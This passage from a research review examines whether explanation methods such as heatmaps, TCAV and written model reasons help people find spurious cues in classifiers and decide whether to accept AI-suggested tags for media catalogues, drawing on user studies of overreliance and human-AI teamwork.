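$$\text{false alarm}=S\bigl(E_S(x^+),\,E_F(x^+)\bigr).$$

The known-signal measure should be high, because the faulty model's heatmap ought to highlight the initials. The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where a reviewer sees only images without the initials. If it is high, the faulty model's heatmaps look normal, so the reviewer has no warning. If the false-alarm measure is high, a sound model's heatmaps look like a faulty model's whenever the initials are present. A variant compares the sound model's heatmap directly with $G$.

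These results are for the hospital's initials with SmoothGrad, which makes many noisy copies of an image and averages how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
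| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Sound model compared with $G$ (high is bad) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The cause-for-concern scores are low, so the two models' heatmaps differed. But a reviewer would normally have only the faulty model's heatmaps and couldn't make this comparison. Two sound models trained separately can also produce different heatmaps, so a difference alone doesn't show that a model is flawed. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reliably expose an unknown signal.

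Heatmaps did even worse with the blurred background. SmoothGrad's known-signal scores were 0.20, 0.18 and 0.30, so it mostly failed to indicate the blur even on images that contained it. If a film tagger relied on the soft focus of one studio's stills, that might be just as hard to detect.

### False alarms

For dog images, SmoothGrad's heatmaps matched the heatmap that would ideally reveal the flaw almost as well when the model was sound (0.73) as when it was faulty (0.76). A simpler method based on the same kind of sensitivity scored higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A reviewer who saw the initials highlighted would have had little reason to suspect one model more than the other.

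*Feature salience* (2026) suggests a possible cause. It concludes from experiments with watermarks and image lightness that attributions depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how much it helps with the task. Sharp white letters on a dark X-ray are very conspicuous, and so are captions and logos on film stills.

A false alarm about a tag could lead an editor to discard a good model or spend days removing harmless captions from its training photos. A highlighted caption should therefore be a reason to test the model before judging it.

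The arithmetic depends on how suspicious the caption was to begin with. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before anyone looks at a heatmap, that the model relies on the caption. Let $h$ be the chance that the heatmap highlights the caption if the model relies on it, and $f$ the chance that it does so anyway. Once an operator sees the caption highlighted,

$$P(\text{model relies on it})=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

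Suppose, for illustration, that $h=0.8$ and $f=0.5$. If nobody had reason to suspect the caption and $\pi$ was 2%, the highlight raises the chance to only 3%. If a colleague had noticed that captioned photos got the tag unusually often and $\pi$ was 50%, the highlight raises it to 62%.

Pasting the caption onto other photos, like the watermark onto the sports car, is much more informative. If an engineer pastes it onto 20 photos that the model hasn't given the tag, a faulty model would add the tag to more than 17 on average and a sound one to fewer than two, by Adebayo and colleagues' cut-offs.

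### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to review a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

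Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw the results of TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much a class depends on a concept that a person has named. To test for a hospital's initials, someone collects images that contain them. A simple classifier then learns to separate those images from others, using the numbers inside the network, and this gives a direction $v$ that leads towards "has initials". The sensitivity of class $k$ is

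$$\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v,$$

where $h$ now stands for the network's internal numbers for an image and $f_k$ is the score for the class. If the result is positive, a small step towards "has initials" raises the score.

The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Not told, sound model | Not told, faulty model | Told, sound model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
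| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led people who hadn't been warned to clearly reject the faulty model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Showing influential training images lowered the rating of the non-faulty model just as much.

Among people who had been warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model, and only when the signal was visible. Those who were warned but given no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one.

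The ratings are an indirect measure of whether people spot wrong evidence, because someone can notice a hospital's initials and still recommend the model, or reject it for an unrelated reason. Operators also confirm or reject tags rather than decide whether to use the model.

### Why explanations confirm suspicions better than they raise them

Nearly half the husky students had already thought of snow, and being asked how the classifier told the animals apart gave the others a reason to look for a trick. LIME then showed them a large, familiar feature that they could easily describe. Adebayo and colleagues' participants who hadn't been warned about planted signals had no particular feature in mind.

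To use these methods, a reviewer also needs a particular piece of wrong evidence to check for. To confirm with a heatmap that a model relies on a hospital's initials, the reviewer has to choose an image that contains them and request the heatmap for the class the initials are linked with. With TCAV, someone has to name the concept and collect examples of it. With influential training images, the reviewer has to start from an image with the initials and then notice that the most influential images have them too.

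Explanations can lead people to suspect a problem they hadn't considered, as heatmaps did with the watermark in the horse images. But specialists found that watermark while comparing two models across a whole collection, which is weak evidence that an operator would notice a similar problem while reviewing one tag after another.

People may also notice the wrong evidence and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people who were not railway or AI experts to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. To explain each judgement, the AI showed five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this indicated that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger.

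An instruction video had warned participants that images that were too similar might make the AI less reliable in new situations. Even so, the average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. For 40 people, the background changed the rating by less than five points. Fourteen preferred the same background, and five preferred a varied one.

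When the images varied in the person's distance from the tracks, which does matter, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. So they were most lenient about the irrelevant evidence when the AI seemed to be ignoring the relevant evidence. An earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), found that people didn't distinguish sensible generalisations from plain mistakes in this kind of explanation.

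Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one asked. They may have judged which features mattered for danger, ignoring the rest, instead of judging what the AI was using. An operator asked whether the model has a good reason for tagging a photo "horse" could easily do the same and answer yes because the photo shows a horse in a field.

### Do experts do better?

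Experts know which evidence should matter, so they might spot wrong evidence sooner. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad, missed relevant areas and fell in the wrong places. Five distrusted the model completely, and the other two tended to distrust it.

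The colourful heatmaps clearly didn't fool these radiologists. But the researchers hadn't planted a known flaw, so we can't tell from the complaints whether the model used the wrong evidence or the heatmaps misrepresented the evidence it used.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment that did use deliberately biased models. Clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure, and half of the clinicians saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. The biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment didn't count how many clinicians recognised the bias, but if many did, recognising it hardly improved their diagnoses.

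Biased training data was a primary concern for senior participants in a survey of radiologists, *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026). The survey did not establish whether explanations can reveal such bias. The medical evidence also varies in quality. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

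*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) studies a task closer to cataloguing. Participants marked the parts of artworks that they considered relevant to a class such as "Virgin Mary" or "convex mirror", then ranked heatmaps from seven methods. This tests whether a heatmap matches the parts people consider relevant. If a model recognised the Virgin Mary by the gilded frame, a faithful heatmap would highlight the frame and probably rank last.

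### An operator sees one item at a time

An operator will notice a highlighted watermark during ordinary tagging only if they open a photo that contains it, look at the heatmap for the right tag and find the highlight odd. If the tag is obviously correct, they have little reason to look at the heatmap. An operator who does notice the watermark has seen it in only one photo, so they can't tell whether the highlight is a false alarm or part of a pattern.

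Showing many items with the same tag together would help, but people can also miss patterns in a set. *Two4Two* (2021) describes a pilot study in which 30 people looked at example images and the outputs of a model that classified artificial figures and had two planted biases. Only 43% of participants identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias, though most correctly dismissed features that the model didn't use. In the main study, *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), more elaborate explanations did no better than this simple display. People had trouble interpreting concepts that software had discovered automatically, and images altered to change the model's answer were not significantly better than the examples.

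Newer software can at least put the patterns into words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) first extract the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models then describe each stretch, and another language model lists the recurring concepts. In tests on sound collections with and without planted links, this method reliably revealed shortcuts, such as a classifier using laughter to predict "applause".

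An editor could read such a list once for each tag, rather than relying on operators to notice the laughter in individual recordings. The editor would still have to decide which concepts are suspicious, because the list would also include clapping, which is what the tag means. The abstract reports how well the software found the shortcuts but doesn't report how well people judged the lists.

Once an editor has confirmed a flaw, the tool can warn operators about it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a similar idea with parole decisions, using a chart that showed the model's overall bias and each feature's contribution to it. In a pilot, people understood the size and direction of the bias but struggled with an added detail about its downstream effects. According to the paper's title, the explanations made decisions fairer. For a tagging tool,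 a short instruction such as "This model often mistakes laughter for applause, so listen for clapping" would give the operator something specific to check.

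## Do explanations improve the decision to accept or reject?

An operator can understand a model well and still save wrong tags. People who search the catalogue see only the tags, so they need the operator to accept the right suggestions and reject the wrong ones. Researchers have run many experiments on this, mostly with crowd workers and on tasks different from media tagging. In most of them, explanations made people more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing how professional media taggers work with and without explanations.

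### What would count as an improvement?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that suits tagging, in which a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly. The share of correct suggestions an operator accepts and the share of incorrect suggestions they accept together show how well they do this. The second share measures overreliance.

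Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions and 70 of them are right. The table shows three invented operators.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Tags saved | Saved tags that are correct | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 95% | 60% | 84.5 | 78.7% | 78.5 |
| Explanations make everything more persuasive | 98% | 75% | 91.1 | 75.3% | 76.1 |
| Explanations help only with the wrong ones | 95% | 30% | 75.5 | 88.1% | 87.5 |

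In the second row, the operator saves about two more right tags and 4.5 more wrong ones, so the catalogue gets worse. As before, let $p$ be the share of suggestions that are right, $a$ the share of right ones the operator accepts, and $r$ the share of wrong ones the operator rejects. Then

$$\frac{\text{right tags saved}}{\text{wrong tags saved}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{1-r}.$$

The last fraction is the acceptance rate for right suggestions divided by the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It is 1.58 in the first row, 1.31 in the second and 3.17 in the third. Explanations make the saved tags more reliable only if they raise this fraction. If an operator accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often, the fraction is 1 and the saved tags are no more reliable than the suggestions.

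Most experimenters report the share of correct decisions instead, which can be misleading when the model is accurate. If 90 of the 100 suggestions were right, the same shift from the first row to the second would raise the number of correct decisions from 89.5 to 90.7 but lower the share of saved tags that are correct from 93.4% to 92.2%.

### An experiment with film genres

*A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021) describes the test closest to film tagging. Two hundred crowd workers judged 40 films each. They read each film's plot summary and two or three genres that a simple classifier had suggested, then answered whether the film belonged to all of them. For half the films, at least one genre was wrong.

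Every worker used four versions of the screen, with ten films per version. One version showed only the suggestions. A second added a confidence score for each genre, a third highlighted the sentences that most supported a genre the worker clicked on, and the last included both features. The fourth column below is calculated from the other published figures.

| Screen | Correct decisions | Right sets accepted | Wrong sets accepted | Accepted sets that were right |
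|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 57.7% | 81% | 66% | 55.9% |
| With confidence scores | 57.7% | 82% | 67% | 55.3% |
| With highlights | 60.4% | 80% | 59% | 58.1% |
| With both | 62.2% | 83% | 59% | 59.7% |

With both aids, people accepted fewer of the wrong sets and no fewer of the right ones. Compared with suggestions alone, using both aids led to a statistically significant improvement in correct decisions, but using only highlights did not.

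The improvement was still small. By the arithmetic above, people accepted about 59% of the wrong sets. Qu and colleagues write that people accepted about 40% false positives even in the best case, but that figure matches the share of accepted sets that were wrong.

One of their examples shows how a highlight can expose a mistake. The classifier suggested "crime" for a film about an insurance agent in Los Angeles, and the sentence introducing him had the strongest highlight. The researchers think the word "agent" caused the error. A reader can see that the sentence has nothing to do with crime.

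The aids seemed to help most with difficult genres, although the extra benefit was significant only for "period piece". On films with that suggestion, people decided correctly 38.1% of the time without aids and 51.9% with both. Half the sets in the experiment were right, so guessing would give about 50%, and even with both aids people did hardly better than that on these films. The highlights may have taught some of them what the genre means.

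People took about 45 seconds per film on every screen, so the aids didn't affect speed. When highlights were available, people kept the mouse over the plot for about 30% of the time instead of nearly 50%. This is partly because they were clicking on genres, but they may also have read less of the plot.

A cataloguer's job differs from this because cataloguers know their tag list, decide on each tag separately, and probably see fewer wrong suggestions. The classifier also worked by counting words, whereas a current language model is much less likely to confuse an insurance agent with a secret agent. Its mistakes may be harder to spot from a highlighted sentence.

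### When every suggestion becomes more persuasive

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In earlier experiments, the models had usually been much better than the participants, who could therefore improve just by accepting the models' answers. Bansal and colleagues chose items on which the model and the average person did about equally well.

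Everyone who got help saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were words picked out by LIME or phrases picked out by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, they were short written arguments.

No kind of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the model's answer and confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, and the model alone got 84%. People got 89% right when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for that answer.

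That average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the reviews the model got wrong were ones people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and became more careful. An operator may likewise become more careful after a tool suggests "western" for a film set on a spaceship.

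A highlight can also make a person stop reading too soon. One of the reviews opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and someone who saw only the opening highlighted could easily miss the ending. The same could happen with a film plot if the highlighted sentence describes a haunted house and the last line reveals that the ghosts were the neighbours' children.

Bansal and colleagues therefore tried highlighting the evidence for both answers. In a pilot, this reduced overreliance but helped less when the model was right. They then showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People agreed less with the model in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because people who doubted the model's answer didn't always know the right one. A tagging tool could copy this design by showing the words LIME found to count against a tag.

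Classifying reviews is fairly close to tagging media, since "positive" is a label on a text. But the researchers removed ambiguous reviews so that every remaining one had a clear answer, which would be impossible for many tags in a media catalogue.

### Trials from 2026

Current models can write out their reasons, and two trials published in 2026 tested whether this helps people judge a suggestion. In the more recent one, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings, with photos and specifications, and saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for 75% of them, according to three car experts.

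One group saw only the overall advice. A second also saw the model's verdicts based on the photos alone and on the specifications alone. A third saw a written explanation of the overall advice, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The fourth column below is calculated from the published figures.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accepted advice that was right | Correct decisions |
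|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 56% | 78% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 77% | 63.1% |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 60% | 78% | 63.9% |
| Plus both | 77% | 65% | 78% | 66.9% |

Across all groups, explanations significantly increased the share of correct decisions. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so they got no better at catching mistakes. If the advice had been suggested tags, operators with explanations would have rejected fewer correct ones, but the tags they accepted would have been no more reliable.

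Accepting all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, and even the best group did worse. Across the experiment, people rejected correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

Seeing separate verdicts from the photos and the specifications made people follow the advice more often when the verdicts agreed, and made little difference when they conflicted. The researchers had picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. A film-tagging tool might show that the plot and the poster both point to "horror". In a real catalogue, that agreement may mean the tag is more likely to be right, but the tool's developers should check whether it does before displaying the agreement, because operators will probably take it as confirmation.

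The participants were ordinary buyers, and the researchers excluded professional car dealers. The task resembles media tagging because people used both pictures and text to choose between two answers.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. They gave 320 people a table of facts about a person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and the other half judged whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

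The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanation had a smaller effect, perhaps because it put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. About 30% of people did better than the model with no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23% with the two persuasive kinds, but this difference wasn't significant.

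So a tool can't avoid overreliance just by asking the model for plain, neutral reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two other studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's reasons persuasive even though its prediction was wrong. But Marusich and colleagues' task is less like tagging, because nobody can tell from a table of facts whether a student passed, while an operator can usually open the film to check a tag.

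### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people can accept a wrong answer even with the evidence in front of them, because they weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will do neither and accept the suggestion.

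They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. In the explanation condition, the AI also highlighted its path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the mistake.

In the first study, highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Without a highlighted path, people accepted more wrong exits as the mazes got harder, because the only way to check an exit was to solve the maze. The later studies found less overreliance when explanations were easier to follow (for example, a highlighted path instead of a list of directions) and when correct answers paid more. Paying operators by the number of items they finish gives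 them the opposite incentive.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They compare the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Most explanations in the literature describe which inputs influenced the model, which is rarely enough to tell whether its answer is right.

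They support this with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People working with the AI did better than either alone in only three of the other 24, and in those three, so did people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. At least one of their classifications is also disputable. They count an experiment with a quiz game as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which they both co-wrote, lists what appears to be the same experiment among those where a person working with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

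The argument makes different predictions for different tags. The last column below is inference from it, since nobody has tested these cases.

| Tag and item | What an explanation could point to | Would it help the operator decide? |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" on a photo | The outline of the horse | Hardly, because a glance at the photo is enough |
| "Horse" on a two-hour film | The minute when a horse appears | Yes, it replaces two hours of watching |
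| "Set in one room" on a film | Several scenes in the room | Little, because any other scene could show the tag is wrong |
| "Suspenseful" on a film | Three tense scenes | Only partly, because the rest of the film and the house rule matter too |

Checking a tag on the photo is like checking the small maze, and checking one on the film is like checking the large one. Even for the film, looking at the moment the explanation points to can confirm a tag but can't rule it out. If the operator jumps to minute 47 and finds a horse, the tag is right, but if they find a donkey, there may still be a horse in minute 80.

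No scene can prove that a film is "suspenseful". Psychologists who study group decisions distinguish problems with an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others from matters of judgement, where the group can only agree. Fok and Weld's argument suggests that explanations will do little for matters of judgement. An editor can make a tag easier to demonstrate by writing a rule for it, such as "the threat to the main character lasts for most of the film". The tool can then show the scenes where the threat begins and ends.

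Fok and Weld also describe how a person may reject a correct answer because the explanation gives a bad reason for it. For example, an operator who sees the watermark highlighted for "horse" might reject the tag on a photo of a horse, when they should save the tag and report the watermark. Even if they avoid that mistake, the explanation hasn't saved them any time, because they have to check the photo anyway.

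*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment that fits this argument. Explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept the right ones and discouraged them from accepting the wrong ones. The equivalent in a tagging tool would be a link that lets a person check the scene, the lyric or the line of dialogue.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several kinds of AI support. On one of its tasks, people who saw explanations agreed most often with right answers and overturned the most wrong ones. In Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, however, written arguments for LSAT answers made people worse at catching mistakes. The results may differ because a researcher wrote those earlier arguments and took care to make the ones for wrong answers as logical and concise as the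 others. A model's argument for a wrong answer may contain a gap that a careful reader can find. On another of the 2026 paper's tasks, reasons made people more confident without making them more accurate.

### Making the operator think first

An explanation can help a person notice a model's mistake only if they examine it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 crowd workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to remove and listed the ones it had recognised. When its suggestion was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so that ingredient was visible in the photo but missing from the list.

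People could have caught these mistakes by comparing the list with the photo, but with ordinary explanations they accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions. They picked the right ingredient in only 8% of those cases, compared with 49% for people who had no AI and judged the same meals.

The researchers then tried three ways of making people think before they saw the advice:

- The participant decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
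- The suggestion appeared only after 30 seconds.
- The suggestion appeared only if the participant asked for it.

Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions to 48% and raised correct answers in those cases to 27%. Deciding first was not significantly better than the other two designs. The overall share of correct ingredients barely changed, at 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with the new designs. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people's share of correct answers fell slightly, from 72% to about 67%. The new designs would still be worthwhile for a catalogue where a wrong tag does more harm than a missing one.

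Everyone who saw suggestions in this experiment could also see explanations, so it tests ways of presenting explanations and can't show whether having them is better than having none. Participants found the new designs more complex, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues think people usually form a general opinion of how competent an AI is and act on that, without examining each explanation.

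Operators could enter their own tags before the tagging tool shows its suggestions. This would also produce some tags the model missed. But it takes time, and nobody can think of every suitable tag on a list of thousands, so it may be best to reserve this step for new operators and for tags that people often accept wrongly.

Some tools do the reverse and tick the suggested tags in advance, so an operator who does nothing accepts them all. Annotators who label data for machine learning increasingly work from suggestions too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowd workers labelled texts according to a complex set of definitions, with suggestions from a language model in several formats. The experiment examined whether suggestions make people faster, whether people then understand the material less, and how often they take the suggestion. People who run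 a catalogue should ask the same questions before they fill in any tags in advance. Because the labels were matters of judgement, the task resembles tagging a film "suspenseful" more than solving a maze does.

Testing a model against tags that people confirmed from its own suggestions can also make it look better than it is. In the first row of the invented example, the operator accepts 84.5 of the 100 suggestions. When tested against the saved tags, the model would appear to have a precision of 84.5%, although only 70% of its suggestions were right. In the second row, where explanations make all suggestions more persuasive, the apparent precision rises to 91.1% while the catalogue gets worse.

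The nearest evidence on professionals is observational and comes from cataloguers and from indexers like MEDLINE's. *Better Recommendations* (2025) reviews tools that suggest subject terms to library cataloguers, who then confirm or adjust them. Cataloguers found many of the suggestions valid and useful as a starting list. This is encouraging about the quality of the suggestions, but it doesn't show how many wrong ones cataloguers would have accepted or whether explanations would have helped.

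### Confidence scores, flags and similar examples

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation and quicker to read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the score did as well as those who also saw an explanation. But in the film-genre experiment, the score made no difference by itself and seemed to help only when combined with highlights. People who saw both used the highlights mainly for particular genres, which suggests that the scores influenced where they looked. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* included a task where reasons added only confidence. On that task, people who saw the model's predicted probabilities overturned the most wrong answers and people who saw its reasons overturned the fewest, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

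A score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about 70% of suggestions scored 0.7 are right. Qu and colleagues chose a classifier whose scores had this property. There may be too few examples of a rare tag to check whether its scores are accurate, so scores are least dependable for rare tags, which are the ones operators most need help with.

Library tools can also flag a suggested term as too broad or too narrow, as a prototype at the Library of Congress did. Such flags could have been more useful than a heatmap on Wikimedia Commons, because many of the bad tags there were too general or duplicated a more specific one. Software can detect the duplicates from the links between database entries, without the model.

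Showing similar items that already have the tag is a third option. Fok and Weld's table includes one such experiment, in which people classified images with the help of the most similar known examples. People and AI together did better than either alone, with or without the examples.

Similar items might be more useful for tags that depend on judgement. An operator unsure about "suspenseful" could see three films that the catalogue's editors had given the tag and three they had considered for it and rejected. These examples would show how much suspense the house rule requires, which a highlighted plot can't do. The operator would be comparing films, and people agree fairly well on comparisons for some tags. A person would have to choose the examples, or at least confirm them, because the operator would learn the wrong rule from wrongly tagged films.

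### Is the operator better than the model?

If a model is more accurate than the operator, asking the operator to decide can make the tags worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

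People working with AI did better than people alone ($g=0.64$), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$). Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference. The result depended on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better ($g=0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g=-0.54$).

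Two tasks from the same earlier study illustrate this. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. A cataloguer who knows silent film well is probably like the people identifying birds. Someone checking subject tags on documentaries in a field they know nothing about may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews, and the tags might be more accurate without their corrections.

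In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second figure comes from a much smaller set of results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself.

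This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, a more favorable result than in 2024. But this doesn't show that explanations help people catch mistakes, because when the AI is better at the task than the person, anything that makes the person accept more of its answers will bring their results closer to the AI's. The analysis was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways besides the explanations.

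Results were better on both comparisons in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task, instead of the person reviewing everything the AI had done. In a catalogue, the model might apply the tag "black and white" by itself, leaving the operator more time to judge "suspenseful".

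## What should happen after the operator's verdict?

An operator's verdict determines whether a tag goes into the catalogue. It can also help engineers improve the model, but only if the tool records more than "accepted" or "rejected".

### Four cases

A suggested tag can be true or false, and the evidence behind it can be good or bad. Evidence counts as good here if it is really connected to the tag's meaning, even if it isn't enough to justify the tag.

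| Tag | Evidence | Example | Catalogue | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Good | "Horse", because of the horse | Save | No action |
| True | Bad | "Horse", because of a watermark | Save | Report the watermark as a fault |
| False | Bad | "Horse" on a sports car, because of a watermark | Reject | Report the watermark as a fault |
| False | Good | "Electric guitar" on an acoustic guitar, because of the fretboard | Reject | Record the right tag, and check that the rule for the tag is clear |

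The second row, where the tag is right but the model's reason is bad, is the easiest to get wrong. The operator should still save the tag, because someone searching for horses needs to find that photo. Rejecting it would also add a false "no horse" label to the next round of training data.

People can let bad explanations affect their opinion of correct answers. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, showed 17 students three sessions in which a simulated AI learned to classify small patterns, making identical predictions each time. Without explanations, 11 students believed the AI had learned to classify correctly. The number was 13 when the explanations ended up highlighting the right squares, and five when they didn't. The sample is tiny and the students were judging the AI as a whole, but an operator who can only confirm or reject a tag might well reject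 a correct one because its explanation is bad.

Teso and Kersting list only three cases, because they treat the explanation of a wrong prediction as necessarily wrong. For media tags, this leaves out suggestions such as "green" for the countryside photo on Wikimedia Commons, where the evidence was good but the tag was unwanted. An engineer can't fix that by correcting how the model reads photos, because the model lacks the catalogue's tagging rule.

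### How confirmed tags can strengthen a shortcut

A single "confirm" button records the cases in the first two rows of the table the same way, so an engineer who sees that operators accepted every "horse" suggestion has no reason to look for a watermark.

Retraining on those records can make things worse. In the invented test from earlier, 20 of 100 horse photos have a watermark. The model finds all 20 and 60 of the other 80, and operators confirm all 80 suggestions. Watermarks are now on 25% of the photos tagged "horse", compared with 20% of all the horse photos. If the training software treats a missing tag as a "no", the 20 horse photos the model missed also become examples of photos without horses, and none of them has a watermark. Suppose the retrained model relies more on the watermark, and in the next 100 such photos it finds all 20 with a watermark but only 40 of the other 80. Watermarks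 are then on 33% of the newly confirmed photos.

The second step is an assumption, but a plausible one. In an experiment with photos of faces, *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) gradually strengthened the link between age and gender in the training data. As the link grew stronger, the model relied on it more and became less accurate on faces that broke the pattern. Collecting more photos from the same source wouldn't help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the misleading cue would be just as common in the new ones.

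*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) warns that when operators accept wrong tags, they may reinforce a model whose suggestions are updated as people work, although the annotators in the study stayed critical of suggestions that were not updated.

Having operators tag a random sample of items from scratch can weaken this loop, even without explanations. The sample would include images of horses that the model missed. But the sample alone wouldn't reveal the watermark, which would still be on a fifth of the horse images.

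### Deleting misleading words

The simplest response to a reported fault is to stop the model from using the bad evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on their newsgroup classifier, which relied on message headers.

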